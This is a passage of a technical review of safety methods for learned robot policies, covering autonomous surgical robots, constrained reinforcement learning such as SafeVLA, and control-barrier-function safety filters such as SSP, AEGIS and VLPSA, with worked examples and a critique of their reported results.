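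The clipping and cutting phase has 17 steps. One instrument grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls it aside. The other places three clips on the left tube, usually the cystic duct, and returns to its starting position after each one. It then cuts the tube, returns again, and repeats the sequence on the right tube, usually the artery. Even if each step had only an independent 1% chance of failing for good, about one operation in six would fail.

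Two networks share the work. Every three seconds, a high-level policy looks at the five most recent images from the endoscope and produces three outputs:

- an instruction for the current step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube
- a flag that marks whether something has gone wrong
- a corrective instruction, such as moving the right gripper away from the surgeon

The low-level policy receives the correction if the flag is on, and the instruction for the step otherwise. The policy combines this text with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the instruments, and predicts about two seconds of movement. The robot executes only the first 20 to 30 time steps before the policy predicts again.

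The training data shows how much the system depends on practised recoveries. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,300 short demonstrations on 34 gallbladders, roughly 20 hours in all. In about 28% of them, the operator deliberately started from a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and recorded the recovery. The theory of compounding error implies that such data is needed. The operators were two research assistants trained by a surgical resident. To get many repetitions from one gallbladder, they used clips that could not latch and stopped the scissors before the blades closed. Only the last repetition of each task used a working clip or made a real cut.

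### Behind the 100%

In these operations, the robot corrected its own mistakes an average of six times per procedure, according to ZME Science, which would be nearly 50 corrections over the eight gallbladders. Videos on the project page of *SRT-H* (2025) show three kinds of mistake: the grasper missed the gallbladder, the clip applier overshot its target, and the robot moved to clip both tubes at once before the high-level policy redirected it.

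Recovering from errors like these is a real strength, and we would learn less about how a system copes if it never had to recover. But some of these errors are more dangerous than others. A missed grasp delays the operation by a few seconds, while closing a clip across both tubes would be a surgical error. An operation in which that nearly happened counts the same toward the success rate as one in which it didn't.

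*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also reports how accurately the high-level policy made decisions. The policy chose the right next step 97% of the time, set the flag correctly 95% of the time, and picked the right one of 18 correction types 70% of the time. With a decision every three seconds, 95% accuracy means about one wrong flag a minute. Most of these errors probably do little damage because the next decision comes soon, but open scissors beside an artery could injure it within three seconds.

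The researchers also compared the robot with an expert surgeon in a preliminary test. The robot's instruments travelled a shorter distance and moved more smoothly, but it was about 41% slower. Both used modified instruments that imitated clipping and cutting without clipping or cutting anything, so that they could work on the same tissue. Path length and smoothness don't measure the effect on the tissue, and an instrument that moves smoothly can still pull too hard.

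People had also made the task much easier in advance. For the training data, they dissected the tissue around the duct and artery until both were clearly visible, held the organ still with a third arm, put a rack underneath to prevent tearing and clamped the duct to keep bile from leaking. They excluded about 10% of the organs because the tubes crossed or the artery branched. Hansen and colleagues do not indicate that the robot could have recognised such an organ and refused to start. During the test operations, the robot paused while a person loaded each clip or changed the tool.

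An operation on a living patient would add bleeding, breathing and fogged lenses. The project page shows the robot working with red dye in place of blood, which changes the colours but does not flow from a cut vessel. The cameras on the instruments are too bulky for keyhole surgery ports, and depth is hard to judge without them. Eight successes in eight attempts are consistent with a true failure rate of almost one in three.

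Kim and colleagues say that moving to live surgery needs further study. According to ZME Science, they want the system to estimate its uncertainty and signal when that uncertainty is high. A surgeon can already override it by voice or touchscreen. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the surgeon would supervise the robot and could stop it and finish by hand. This supervision offers little protection against a brief spike in force.

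### Outcomes in live animals

Testing on live animals lets researchers check whether a repair holds after the robot has finished. An earlier robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), stitched pig intestines back together. It plans its stitches using explicit rules and models, so it is not a learned controller in the sense used here, but its tests show what a fuller safety assessment could include. The researchers operated on live pigs and counted stitches and stitching mistakes, measured the pressure at which the join leaked and how much it narrowed the bowel, and weighed the animals at surgery and at the end of the study. They compared the results with stitching by hand.

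STAR needed a much more controlled setting to achieve this. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* reports that the first version needed a large incision and considerable human guidance. In 2022, a newer version operated on four live pigs through small openings, but it relied on specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan made in advance.

Yee and colleagues have since tested learned policies on live animals too, in operations on rabbits. These show that a policy can work in moving, bleeding tissue. To judge whether it worked safely, one would want the kind of measurements taken on STAR's pigs, along with the peak force on every structure the instrument touched.

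### What a factory trial would have to count

The Mercedes-Benz and Xiaomi trials described earlier reported completion rates. In the simulated tabletop tasks, π0.5 completed the task unsafely about six times for every time it failed. That ratio won't be the same in a car plant, where the parts are different and engineers have arranged the space around the robot, but it shows that a robot can have a low failure rate and still collide with things often.

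Factories could collect most of the missing figures cheaply. Motor drives already measure current, which engineers can use to estimate unusual contact forces, and the safety hardware can log every protective stop. Someone would have to record each time a worker stepped in. They would also have to inspect the parts and fixtures for damage, even after cycles that counted as successful, because a robot can dent a bracket and still place it in the right tray.

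These counts also need to cover enough hours of operation to include rare events. If Xiaomi's robot struck a fixture on average once every 40 hours of operation, its three-hour trial would have had only about a 7% chance of including a strike.

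## Can a policy be trained to avoid unsafe motions?

Rewarding a policy only for finishing its task does not discourage collisions along the way. A developer can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each safety violation, but the right size is hard to guess. If the penalty is too small, the policy will still commit violations that save time, and if it is too large, the policy may earn the most reward by hardly moving.

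In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead decides how many violations to tolerate, and the training program adjusts the penalty for violations until the policy stays within that limit.

### A price that rises with violations

At each step t of a run, the policy earns a reward rₜ and incurs a safety cost cₜ, for example 1 if the arm hits something and 0 otherwise. The aim of training is to

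maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ b

where E is the average over runs, b is the budget, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. To solve this, the program scores the policy by its reward minus λ times its cost. The multiplier λ is the current price of a violation.

In each update, the program runs the policy in many simulated scenes and records rewards and safety violations. If the average number of violations per run is above the limit, the program raises λ in proportion to the excess. If the average is below the limit, it lowers λ in proportion to the difference, but never below zero. It then makes an action more likely if the action's above-average reward exceeds λ times its above-average violations, and less likely otherwise. Suppose the limit is 2.3 violations per run and λ changes by 0.035 for each violation above or below it. If the policy averages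 12.3 violations, λ rises by 0.35 in one update. Once the policy averages 1.3, λ falls by 0.035 per update, and reward slowly regains influence.

### What a budget of 0.01 permits

The budget limits only the average number of violations across runs. With a budget of 0.01 violations per cycle, a production line that runs 10,000 cycles a day can have 100 violations a day and still meet it. All 100 could be collisions in a single cycle. If every violation has the same weight, a light touch also uses as much of the budget as a crushed hand.

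Setting the budget to zero doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid violations. A true average of zero would rule them out, but the program estimates the average from a limited number of runs. A thousand clean runs are still consistent with a violation in 0.3% of cycles, or 30 a day on the same line. A zero budget also means that λ can never fall, so each stray violation permanently raises the penalty and training drifts towards a policy that does very little.

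### SafeVLA's household robot

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to a VLA for a simulated household robot with a mobile base and an arm. (This group is separate from the Zhang and colleagues who studied action chunks and from the developers of SafeVLA-Bench.) The robot had to find an object in a house, pick up an object in front of it, or fetch one, which combines the two. The researchers started with a policy trained by imitation and trained it further with 15 to 25 million steps of trial and error. They tested it on 171 to 200 tasks of each kind, in houses not in the training data.

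Five kinds of event each cost 1:

- a collision in a tight corner
- a collision with something that had been in view earlier but no longer was
- contact that disturbs a cluster of fragile objects
- an action that dislodges a precariously balanced object, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- contact with dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

The table compares SafeVLA with two other ways of continuing the training, one with no safety cost and one with a fixed penalty.

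| Task | Success, no safety cost | Success, fixed penalty | Success, SafeVLA | Violations per run, no safety cost | Violations, fixed penalty | Violations, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 82.2% | 75.0% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Pick up | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Fetch | 60.5% | 45.0% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 18.2 | 8.1 |

In total across the three tasks, SafeVLA had 84% fewer violations than training without a safety cost. Its success rate was about 3 points higher on average, which could be chance with so few tasks, but there is no sign that safety reduced success. The fixed penalty did much worse on fetching and made no difference to safety when picking things up. Zhang and colleagues also tested several fixed penalties, and none that met the budget matched SafeVLA's success rate.

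The remaining violations are far too many for a factory. A robot making 10,000 pick-ups a day would commit 3,700 violations, even at the best rate of 0.37 per pick-up. The researchers set the budget at 20% of the violations that occurred without a safety cost, which is 2.3 per run for finding an object. The budget therefore depends on how badly an earlier policy behaved, not on how much harm anyone would accept.

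The total can also fall while one hazard gets worse. When the robot was looking for objects, corner collisions fell from 7.8 to 0.5 per run, but contacts with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065. Over 200 runs that would be 13 contacts instead of 4, which is too few to establish a real increase. Still, Zhang and colleagues' claim that every category improved is true only in comparison with the original imitation policy. The method allows a separate limit for each hazard, but their training procedure added the five costs together.

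### How well the caution carried over

Zhang and colleagues then changed the colours, lighting and materials in the houses, separately and all at once. Success at finding objects dropped by 3 to 6 points. Violations rose from 1.9 per run to between 2.5 and 3.2, exceeding the budget under every change. This was still far below the 12.4 per run recorded in normal houses for the policy trained without a safety cost. With new colours, violations per pick-up rose from 0.4 to 1.8 while success fell by less than 3 points.

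The policy averaged 2.2 violations per run on impossible tasks, compared with 72 for the policy trained without a safety cost, because it usually searched for a while and then stopped moving. Stopping is useful in a factory but less so when a surgical robot is holding a blood vessel.

There is less evidence that the policy would avoid a new kind of hazard. The researchers had GPT-4 propose five more categories of violation, such as knocking objects over or hitting walls, and found large reductions in those too. But the original five signals already covered at least 95% of the violations in each new category. When the researchers trained the policy in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, it had 5.0 violations per run in the normal test, compared with 1.9 after the full training. The training scenes apparently need to contain the hazards the policy should learn to avoid.

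The simulated robot is also a poor model of a surgical or industrial arm. It chose from 20 fixed actions, such as moving its base by 20 cm or its arm by 2 or 10 cm, and none of the costs measured force. Zhang and colleagues also ran a pick-up policy on two real Realman arms, but they published videos without violation counts. On those arms, separate software converted the camera images into object positions, which made the policy's task easier. Fan and colleagues tried preference training on π0.5 with a more comparable arm, also in simulation, and it did not eliminate violations either.

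### Learning from violations without causing them

A policy trained by trial and error has collisions while it learns to avoid them. SafeVLA's policy took about a million training steps to bring its average below the limit of 2.3 violations per run. Each run lasted at most 600 steps, so the robot went through at least 1,700 runs and committed thousands of violations before it met the limit. Developers can accept that many violations only in a simulator, and soft tissue is hard to simulate accurately.

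*SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator with a network that predicts video of the results of the robot's actions, and trains the policy using a measure of how unsafe those results are. Training this way avoids real collisions, but the policy can learn only about dangers that the video network predicts correctly.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) addresses the trade-off between reward and cost by training a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state. Training maximises reward when the robot can avoid one and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. A vision-language model scores the danger in the images, so nobody has to label each step by hand. The paper reports 57% lower safety costs on average and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. The average improvement is clear, but the basic problem remains because the method still relies on a network's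 estimate of what is safe.

### Correcting a movement while the network generates it

A barrier function is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A rule based on this function limits how fast the robot may approach the edge. An outside filter applies the rule to finished commands. A flow-matching policy builds each action chunk over several passes, so other software can correct the draft between passes, before the commands are finished.

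Suppose a gripper is heading for a bottle and would hit it on the eighth command unless it moved 40 mm to the side. A filter that checks one command at a time does nothing until the gripper is close, and then has to make a large correction or stop the arm. Software that checks the whole chunk of commands can shift each of the first eight by 5 mm.

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, used this approach with π0.5, which drafts ten commands and refines them over ten passes. After each pass, their software predicts where the gripper would go, measures its distance from every obstacle, and computes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier rule at all ten steps. The network receives the corrected draft in the next pass and can adapt the rest of the movement to it, which it cannot do when an outside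 filter makes the correction.

They compared this with AEGIS, a filter presented in *VLSA* (2025) that corrects single finished actions. On simulated tabletop tasks with added obstacles, correcting the drafts raised the success rate from 68% to 82%. The share of runs without a collision rose only from 78% to 83%, even though the simulator supplied the exact obstacle positions. The method models the gripper as an ellipsoid and the obstacles as spheres but does not model the rest of the arm, which may explain some of the remaining collisions.

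In 2026, *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* tested a similar idea on a real SO-101 arm controlled by π0. It combines the safety margins of all the steps in a chunk into one smooth function. The usual formula for this is

−(1/κ) log Σ exp(−κhᵢ)

where hᵢ is the margin at step i and κ sets how closely the result follows the smallest margin. The result is never larger than the smallest margin, so keeping it positive keeps every step safe. For ten steps with margins of 10 mm each and κ = 1 per mm, it is 7.7 mm, which makes the correction slightly more cautious than necessary.

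The unsafe regions in the experiment were the space beyond a flat boundary above the table and the inside of a sphere.

| Method | Runs without a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 15% | 75% |
| Outside filter | 68% | 68% |
| Barrier inside generation | 100% | 77% |

The experiment had just over 150 trials across the three methods. Even if every trial had used the new method, a perfect score would be consistent with a true violation rate of about 2%. The outside filter's 68% is surprisingly low for boundaries this simple, so the new method's advantage over it may be due as much to how the researchers built that filter as to the benefit of correcting earlier.

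Both methods change how the network generates movements without retraining it, so the policy itself has not learned to avoid unsafe motions. If someone switches the correction off, the original behaviour returns.

### Training with the correction switched on

Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActSafeGuard* that if a policy's movements are corrected only in use, the network learns as if the robot would carry them out unchanged, but the arm then receives the corrected movements. They therefore apply the same correction in training and in use.

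The correction shortens any step of the generation that would cross a limit. If the draft has the gripper at 290 mm, the limit is 300 mm, and the next pass would add 20 mm, the software halves the whole step. During training, the software computes the error after this shortening. Lengthening a step that already reaches the limit changes nothing, so the network can reduce its error only by changing the step's direction, and it learns to move along the boundary.

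All the commands stayed within the limits. On four tasks, π0.5's average success rose from 75% to between 80% and 82%, mostly because of one task that the original policy had completed only 21% of the time. The success rate of a second model, Fast-WAM, stayed close to its original 83%. Cutting off its excess movements in the standard way gave 80% to 82%, so training with the correction helped that model only slightly.

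The guarantee covers limits on position and speed that engineers can write as a set of linear inequalities. The inequalities describe a convex region, meaning a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. The free space around an artery or a bottle isn't convex, so engineers would have to divide it into convex pieces or use another method. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) extends the approach to limits that can only be checked with a program that returns yes or no for each movement, and reports safer movements around obstacles without a loss of performance.

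### Trained-in caution or an outside check?

The best argument for training is that the safety signal is needed only during training. To find precariously balanced objects, SafeVLA's simulator gives every object a tiny push and records which ones move. No robot could do that in a real kitchen, but a policy might learn what such objects look like. Surgical researchers could put a force sensor under a phantom, penalise hard pulls during training, and then use the policy without the sensor. Writing a geometric rule for when tissue is about to tear would be far harder. Training can also produce smoother movements, because the policy can plan a detour early.

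*VLSA* argues for a check outside the policy because a policy trained under constraints still depends on the network's probabilistic outputs at run time. SafeVLA's results under new colours and lighting support this. A rule that stops the gripper 20 mm from a known boundary is no weaker when the walls are a different colour, and engineers can test it once and keep it when they retrain the policy. But it protects only against hazards that someone has specified and that the robot can locate.

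For a motion that must never happen, such as entering a no-go zone, there is a stronger case for relying on the outside check than on training, since none of these training results comes close to an acceptable violation rate. Training is still worth doing for hazards that no one can specify, and to make the check intervene less often. If training cuts attempted violations from 100 a day to 5 and the check stops 99% of them, the expected number of completed violations falls from one a day to one every 20 days. This assumes the check works equally well on the remaining attempts, which may not be true if it uses the same camera as the policy. If someone bumps that camera, the policy may steer towards an artery and the check may fail to stop it because it also has the artery in the wrong place.

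## How does a safety filter change an unsafe command, and what does its guarantee assume?

A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot. It checks each command and changes any that would violate a safety constraint. Many filters come with a proof that the robot will never enter a forbidden region. The proof relies on assumptions about how the robot moves, where the region is, and what the motors can do. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the robot can still collide.

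### The nearest safe command

Suppose a surgeon has marked a spherical no-go zone with a radius of 10 mm around an artery. The tool is 20 mm from the sphere's centre, and the policy commands it to move straight towards the centre at 30 mm per second. Assume for now that the tool moves at exactly the commanded velocity.

The filter needs a function h that is positive outside the zone and zero on its surface. For a sphere, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, use

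h = d² − r²

where d is the tool's distance from the centre and r is the radius. Here h is 400 − 100 = 300. When the tool approaches at speed v, h changes at a rate of −2dv, or −40v at this distance. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where the constant γ sets how quickly the tool may use up its margin. If some available command satisfies this condition in every safe state, h is a control barrier function (CBF). The condition keeps the tool out because h can shrink no faster than the exponential h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. With γ = 2 per second, the condition becomes −40v ≥ −600, so the filter cuts the approach from 30 to 15 mm per second.

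Most commands also have a sideways part. To change the command as little as possible, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to 2(x − c)·u ≥ −γh

where u is the velocity sent to the robot, u_policy is the velocity the policy commanded, x is the tool's position and c is the centre of the zone. The left side of the constraint is dh/dt for motion in any direction. If the policy's command satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it adds just enough velocity away from the centre to meet the limit. A command of 30 mm per second towards the centre and 10 sideways becomes 15 and 10. Each additional zone adds one inequality, and a standard solver finds the nearest command that satisfies them all.

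If the policy keeps commanding 30 mm per second, the tool will be 11.9 mm from the centre after one second and moving at 3.4 mm per second. It never reaches the surface, but it doesn't go round the zone, because the filter removes only the dangerous part of a command and a head-on command has no sideways part. The tool stays near the surface until the policy commands something else.

A larger γ makes the filter intervene later, which disturbs the task less but leaves less room for errors. With γ = 2, the filter starts to slow a tool approaching at 30 mm per second when the tool is 23 mm from the surface. With γ = 10, it starts at 3.4 mm. When Hu and colleagues raised γ from 5 to 25 for a simulated robot following a straight line past a zone, the average safety margin fell from 99 to 48 mm.

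### Errors in the model and the map

A real tool doesn't move at exactly the commanded velocity. If it may approach up to 3 mm per second faster than the model predicts, the condition becomes

2d(v + 3) ≤ γ(d² − r²)

and the limit at 20 mm drops from 15 to 12 mm per second. If the measured position may also be off by 1 mm, the condition has to hold for every position within that range. In the worst case the tool is really 19 mm from the centre, which lowers the limit to 10.7 mm per second.

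The filter's proof covers only the zone on its map, which may be in the wrong place. Suppose the artery lies 5 mm nearer to the tool than the map shows. The tool can still come within 10 mm of the mapped centre, where it is 5 mm from the real centre and therefore 5 mm inside the real zone. To prevent this, an engineer can enlarge the mapped radius by the largest expected error. With a radius of 15 mm, the permitted approach speed at 20 mm drops to 8.75 mm per second, and the tool can no longer reach some safe tissue.

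The proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a real filter holds each command until the next control step. Close to the surface, the permitted speed is about γ times the remaining gap. At 20 steps per second and γ = 2, the tool covers a tenth of the gap in one step, which is harmless. At 10 steps per second and γ = 25, it could cover two and a half times the gap and enter the zone.

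### A filter for a surgical robot

Hu and colleagues built a complete system on this principle, called the Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy (SSP). Instead of assuming that the instrument follows its commands, they trained a small network on 100 demonstrations per task to predict how the tip moves:

ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a

where s is the tip's position and orientation, ṡ its rate of change and a the command. The network learns f and g. Because the command enters only through multiplication by g(s), the CBF condition remains a linear inequality that a solver can handle quickly. The researchers also recorded the network's largest errors in predicting the tip's speed and its next position. These errors tighten the condition in the same way as the 3 mm per second and the 1 mm in the example.

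The filter enforces two constraints. The spatial one keeps the tip out of a sphere or cylinder. The behavioural one keeps the tip close to states that occur in the demonstrations, since the network's predictions are unreliable elsewhere. Its barrier function is

D² − ‖s − s_nearest‖²

where s_nearest is the closest demonstrated state and D is the largest distance allowed. The researchers set D to 0.5. If that is in metres, it is a loose limit, because the reference paths in their simpler tests were only 0.30 to 0.75 m long.

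SSP was tested in SurRoL, a simulator of the da Vinci research robot (dVRK), with a no-go zone in the way of each task. The filter corrected three base policies: DEX, which learns by trial and error guided by demonstrations; a diffusion policy trained by imitation; and a conventional controller that follows a given path. The table shows the share of runs that completed the task without entering the zone, before and after adding the filter. Each figure comes from 60 runs.

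| Zone | Task | DEX | Diffusion policy | Path follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | Reach a needle | 50% → 100% | 42% → 50% | 8% → 27% |
| Cylinder | Pick up a needle | 0% → 87% | 0% → 12% | 0% → 88% |
| Cylinder | Retrieve gauze | 12% → 68% | 13% → 20% | 2% → 98% |
| Cylinder | Move a block between pegs | 32% → 65% | 0% → 65% | 12% → 20% |
| Sphere | Reach a needle | 30% → 100% | 18% → 45% | 8% → 100% |
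| Sphere | Pick up a needle | 0% → 62% | 3% → 12% | 0% → 87% |
| Sphere | Retrieve gauze | 40% → 82% | 7% → 28% | 0% → 100% |
| Sphere | Move a block between pegs | 27% → 55% | 0% → 97% | 17% → 22% |

The filter reduced the average share of runs that entered the zone from 69% to zero with DEX, from 87% to 7% with the diffusion policy, and from 87% to 3% with the path follower. The worst results with the filter were still far from a guarantee. Near a cylinder, 18% of runs entered the zone when the diffusion policy retrieved gauze, and 17% did when the path follower reached for a needle.

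The diffusion policy also shows that a filter can prevent collisions without making a policy useful. When the filtered policy had to pick up a needle, it entered the zone in at most 5% of runs but completed the task safely in only 12%. In more than 80% of runs, it did neither. Hu and colleagues don't explain why. The tool may have got stuck at the edge of the zone, or the filter may have pushed it into positions that were rare in the demonstrations, where the policy's commands were poor.

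The paper's figures for overall success are inconsistent with its figures for safe success. Overall success should count every completed run, whether or not the tool entered the zone, so it can't be lower than safe success. But for the filtered path follower picking up a needle near a cylinder, overall success is 78% and safe success is 88%. For the same controller reaching a needle near a cylinder, overall success is listed as 100%, but only 27% of runs were safe successes and 17% entered the zone, so it can't exceed 44%. The overall figures are the same with and without the filter in every row, so they probably describe the unfiltered policies. The paper's conclusion that safety comes without a significant loss of task success is therefore doubtful, particularly for the diffusion policy.

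### What the surgical theorem takes for granted

The theorem in *SSP* states that a robot that starts safe will stay safe. Its proof assumes that while the robot stays close to the demonstrated states, no prediction error will exceed the largest one measured so far. No finite set of measurements can establish that. Even if future steps were just like past ones, a run of 100 steps would have about a 1% chance of containing an error larger than any in 10,000 earlier steps.

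The filter also changes later steps, because it steers the robot along paths the policy would not have chosen. When the diffusion policy picked up a needle near a cylinder, the largest error in predicted speed rose from 0.005 without the filter to 0.024 with it. When the policy moved a block near a sphere, the largest error rose from 0.006 to 0.066. If the filter's error bound came from runs without the filter, the errors in the filtered runs were about 5 and 11 times the bound, and the theorem did not apply to those runs.

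The barrier function treats the instrument as a point at its tip. It would not stop the shaft from pressing on the artery while the tip stayed outside the zone. The zones were fixed in place, and the researchers supplied their positions, so the experiments did not test whether a camera can find an artery.

On a real dVRK, Hu and colleagues tested DEX on picking up needles and gauze, with a forbidden zone between the instrument and its target. The zone was either a sphere of 40 mm radius or a cylinder of 34 mm radius. Over ten trials, the unfiltered policy entered the zone every time and the filtered one never did. This is good evidence that the filter works on real hardware, especially because the policy and the learned model came from the simulator unchanged. But ten trials without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate of about one in four. In a separate demonstration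 on a lung phantom, the filter diverted a planned cut around a sphere of 90 mm radius and then returned to the path, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

### Which objects should a robot avoid?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is meant to work in unmapped scenes, so its safety filter has to detect obstacles itself and distinguish them from objects the robot needs to touch. For example, if the filter treated a cup as an obstacle, it would stop the robot from picking it up.

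AEGIS, the filter presented in *VLSA*, makes this choice once, at the start of a run. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras supply points on its surface, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper. The barrier function is the distance between the obstacle's ellipsoid and a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid, so a positive value means the plane separates the two.

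AEGIS also proves that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if both ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects. Its software can break this assumption, because it removes noise by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre before fitting the ellipsoid, and some of those points may belong to the object. AEGIS lists overly aggressive filtering of points as one cause of the remaining collisions, along with choosing the wrong object and locating it inaccurately.

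Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, treat every movable object as an obstacle except the one the robot is moving toward. They identify that object from one of the VLA's attention heads, a part of the network that weights some areas of the image more than others. In π0.5, they found a head whose weights concentrate on the object the robot is about to grasp or the place where it will put it down. When the weights don't clearly favor one object, the filter treats all of them as obstacles. A tracker updates the objects' positions at every step. Park and colleagues call their barrier function a practical margin, not a formal certificate, because it uses a single, weaker condition that merges the two that together prove two ellipsoids are apart.

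On the real robot in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), two laser scanners and two stereo cameras fill a grid that marks each small cell of the workspace as free or occupied. The software removes the robot itself and the objects it has to handle from the grid and treats anything else that is occupied as an obstacle, so it doesn't need a list of obstacles.

VLPSA turns this grid into a barrier function h by solving Poisson's equation, which sets the sum of h's second derivatives to a negative value throughout the free space, with h fixed at zero on every obstacle surface. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and L and a second derivative of −1, the solution is h = x(L − x)/2, which is zero at both walls and largest halfway between them. In three dimensions, the software solves the equation numerically 40 times a second. The resulting smooth function covers obstacles of any shape,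 whereas an ellipsoid around a concave object such as a mug would also block the free space inside the mug.

### Guarding the gripper or the whole arm

AEGIS and the filter of Park and colleagues protect only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock over a glass. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) places five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each ellipsoid adds one inequality to the optimisation, and a Jacobian converts the commanded tip movement into the movement of that part of the arm. VLPSA covers the whole arm with sample points and enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between the points, so that no obstacle can slip between them. When the robot picks up an object, VLPSA adds points around it.

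All four filters have results on SafeLIBERO, which comes from the work on AEGIS and adds obstacles to 16 of the LIBERO tabletop tasks. The obstacle stands either next to the target or across the robot's path. In the original scoring, a run counts as a collision if the obstacle moves more than 1 mm. All results in the table are for static obstacles and use π0.5 as the policy.

| Filter and tester | Protects | Runs without a collision | Completed without a collision |
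|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, in *VLSA* | Gripper | 17% → 69% | Not reported |
| AEGIS, rerun by Agarwal | Gripper | 17% → 69% | 15% → 50% |
| AEGIS, rerun by Wilkinson and colleagues | Gripper | 23.1% → 73.0% | 18% → 54% |
| Park and colleagues | Gripper | 18% → 73% | 16% → 57% |
| Agarwal | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 17% → 73% | 15% → 52% |
| VLPSA, Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | 23.1% → 91.2% | 18% → 52% |

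Three groups have tested AEGIS with similar results, which makes its benefit more credible than that of most methods covered so far. In its developers' tests, avoidance was higher, at 78%, when the robot could move the gripper but not turn it. Wilkinson and colleagues supplied the correct obstacle labels instead of asking a vision-language model, and they counted collisions differently, so their figures are safest to compare with each other. In their tests, VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS.

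Safe completion, in the last column, varies much less between filters. Every filter raises it to between 50% and 57%, and VLPSA does no better than AEGIS. Wilkinson and colleagues observed that a blocked VLA often kept trying to reach something the filter would not let it touch. In other runs, the robot was already holding an object and needed a long detour that the policy did not plan. The AEGIS paper describes a related problem, in which the filter pushes the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as greater heights, where the policy may behave erratically. A filter can make π0.5 much less destructive, but the robot would still fail too many tasks to be used in a factory.

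In some tasks, avoiding collisions also helps the robot finish. In its developers' tests, AEGIS raised overall completion from 58% to 68%, because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle and then could not reach its target.

A filter prevents more collisions when it protects more than the gripper. In Agarwal, adding the wrist and forearm reduced the collision rate from 31% to 25%, with everything else the same. For VLPSA, protecting the held object mattered most. Removing the points around it lowered the share of collision-free runs from 91% to 77%.

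### How much depends on the cameras?

Most of these results depend on knowing where the obstacle is. In one of Agarwal's tests, moving the filter's ellipsoid 25 mm away from the real obstacle removed 8% of the filter's reduction in collisions, and moving it 50 mm removed 27%. The filter tolerates such errors quite well on a tabletop, probably because the ellipsoids are large compared with the objects. In surgery, an error of 25 mm could put the whole no-go zone in the wrong place.

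Moving obstacles are much harder for a filter that locates them only once. Park and colleagues added obstacles that move during a run and compared their tracking filter with a copy of the AEGIS approach, whose ellipsoid was fixed at the obstacle's exact starting position. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 76% of runs without a filter, 71% with the fixed ellipsoid and 27% with tracking. With static obstacles, tracking was slightly worse than the fixed ellipsoid, because the tracker makes errors and the ellipsoid's position came from the simulator.

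Agarwal found a similar benefit with a tracker that needs less computation and follows points on the obstacle from one camera image to the next. Across six conditions, five with a moving hazard and one with a stationary hazard, the collision rate fell from 66% to 27%. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model named a plausible but wrong object, and the filter protected something that was not in danger.

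*VLSA* attributes the remaining collisions mainly to perception, but Agarwal's results suggest that perfect perception would not prevent them all. Even when the simulator supplied the obstacle's exact position, shape and movement, the robot collided in 22% of runs when the filter protected only the gripper and in 14% when it also protected the wrist and forearm. This is partly because the filter predicts the forearm's motion from the command to the gripper, but the robot's controller may move the joints differently. The elbow and upper arm were also unprotected.

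A small real SO-101 arm touched a hand-carried hazard in 3 of 16 runs with Agarwal's filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. Wilkinson and colleagues showed a real Franka arm placing a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball got in its way, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. They report no collision rate for the real arm, so the 91.2% comes only from simulation.

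### Planning an escape route

The filters above check only the next moment and assume that the arm can change speed instantly. Suppose a factory arm is h = 100 mm from a fixture. With γ = 10 per second, the filter lets it approach at 1 metre per second. If the motors can slow the arm at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 125 mm to stop, so it hits the fixture at about 0.45 metres per second. Every command satisfied the CBF condition until the motors could no longer slow the arm quickly enough to meet it.

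A predictive safety filter accounts for such limits by planning ahead. At every step it searches for a series of commands, all within the motors' limits, that starts as close as possible to the policy's command and ends in a terminal set. This is a set of states where the robot can safely remain, such as standing still away from any obstacle. If such a series can start with the policy's own command, the filter passes that command on. In the factory example, another tenth of a second at full speed would use 100 mm and leave the arm needing 125 mm to stop, so the filter would allow it at 300 mm from the fixture but not at 200 mm.

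According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, the guarantee requires the terminal set to be invariant, meaning that a robot inside it can always stay inside. If the filter found a safe plan at the last step, the rest of that plan is still available now, and when it ends the robot can stay in the terminal set. The filter therefore always has a safe plan, provided that the robot and the obstacles move as the model predicts.

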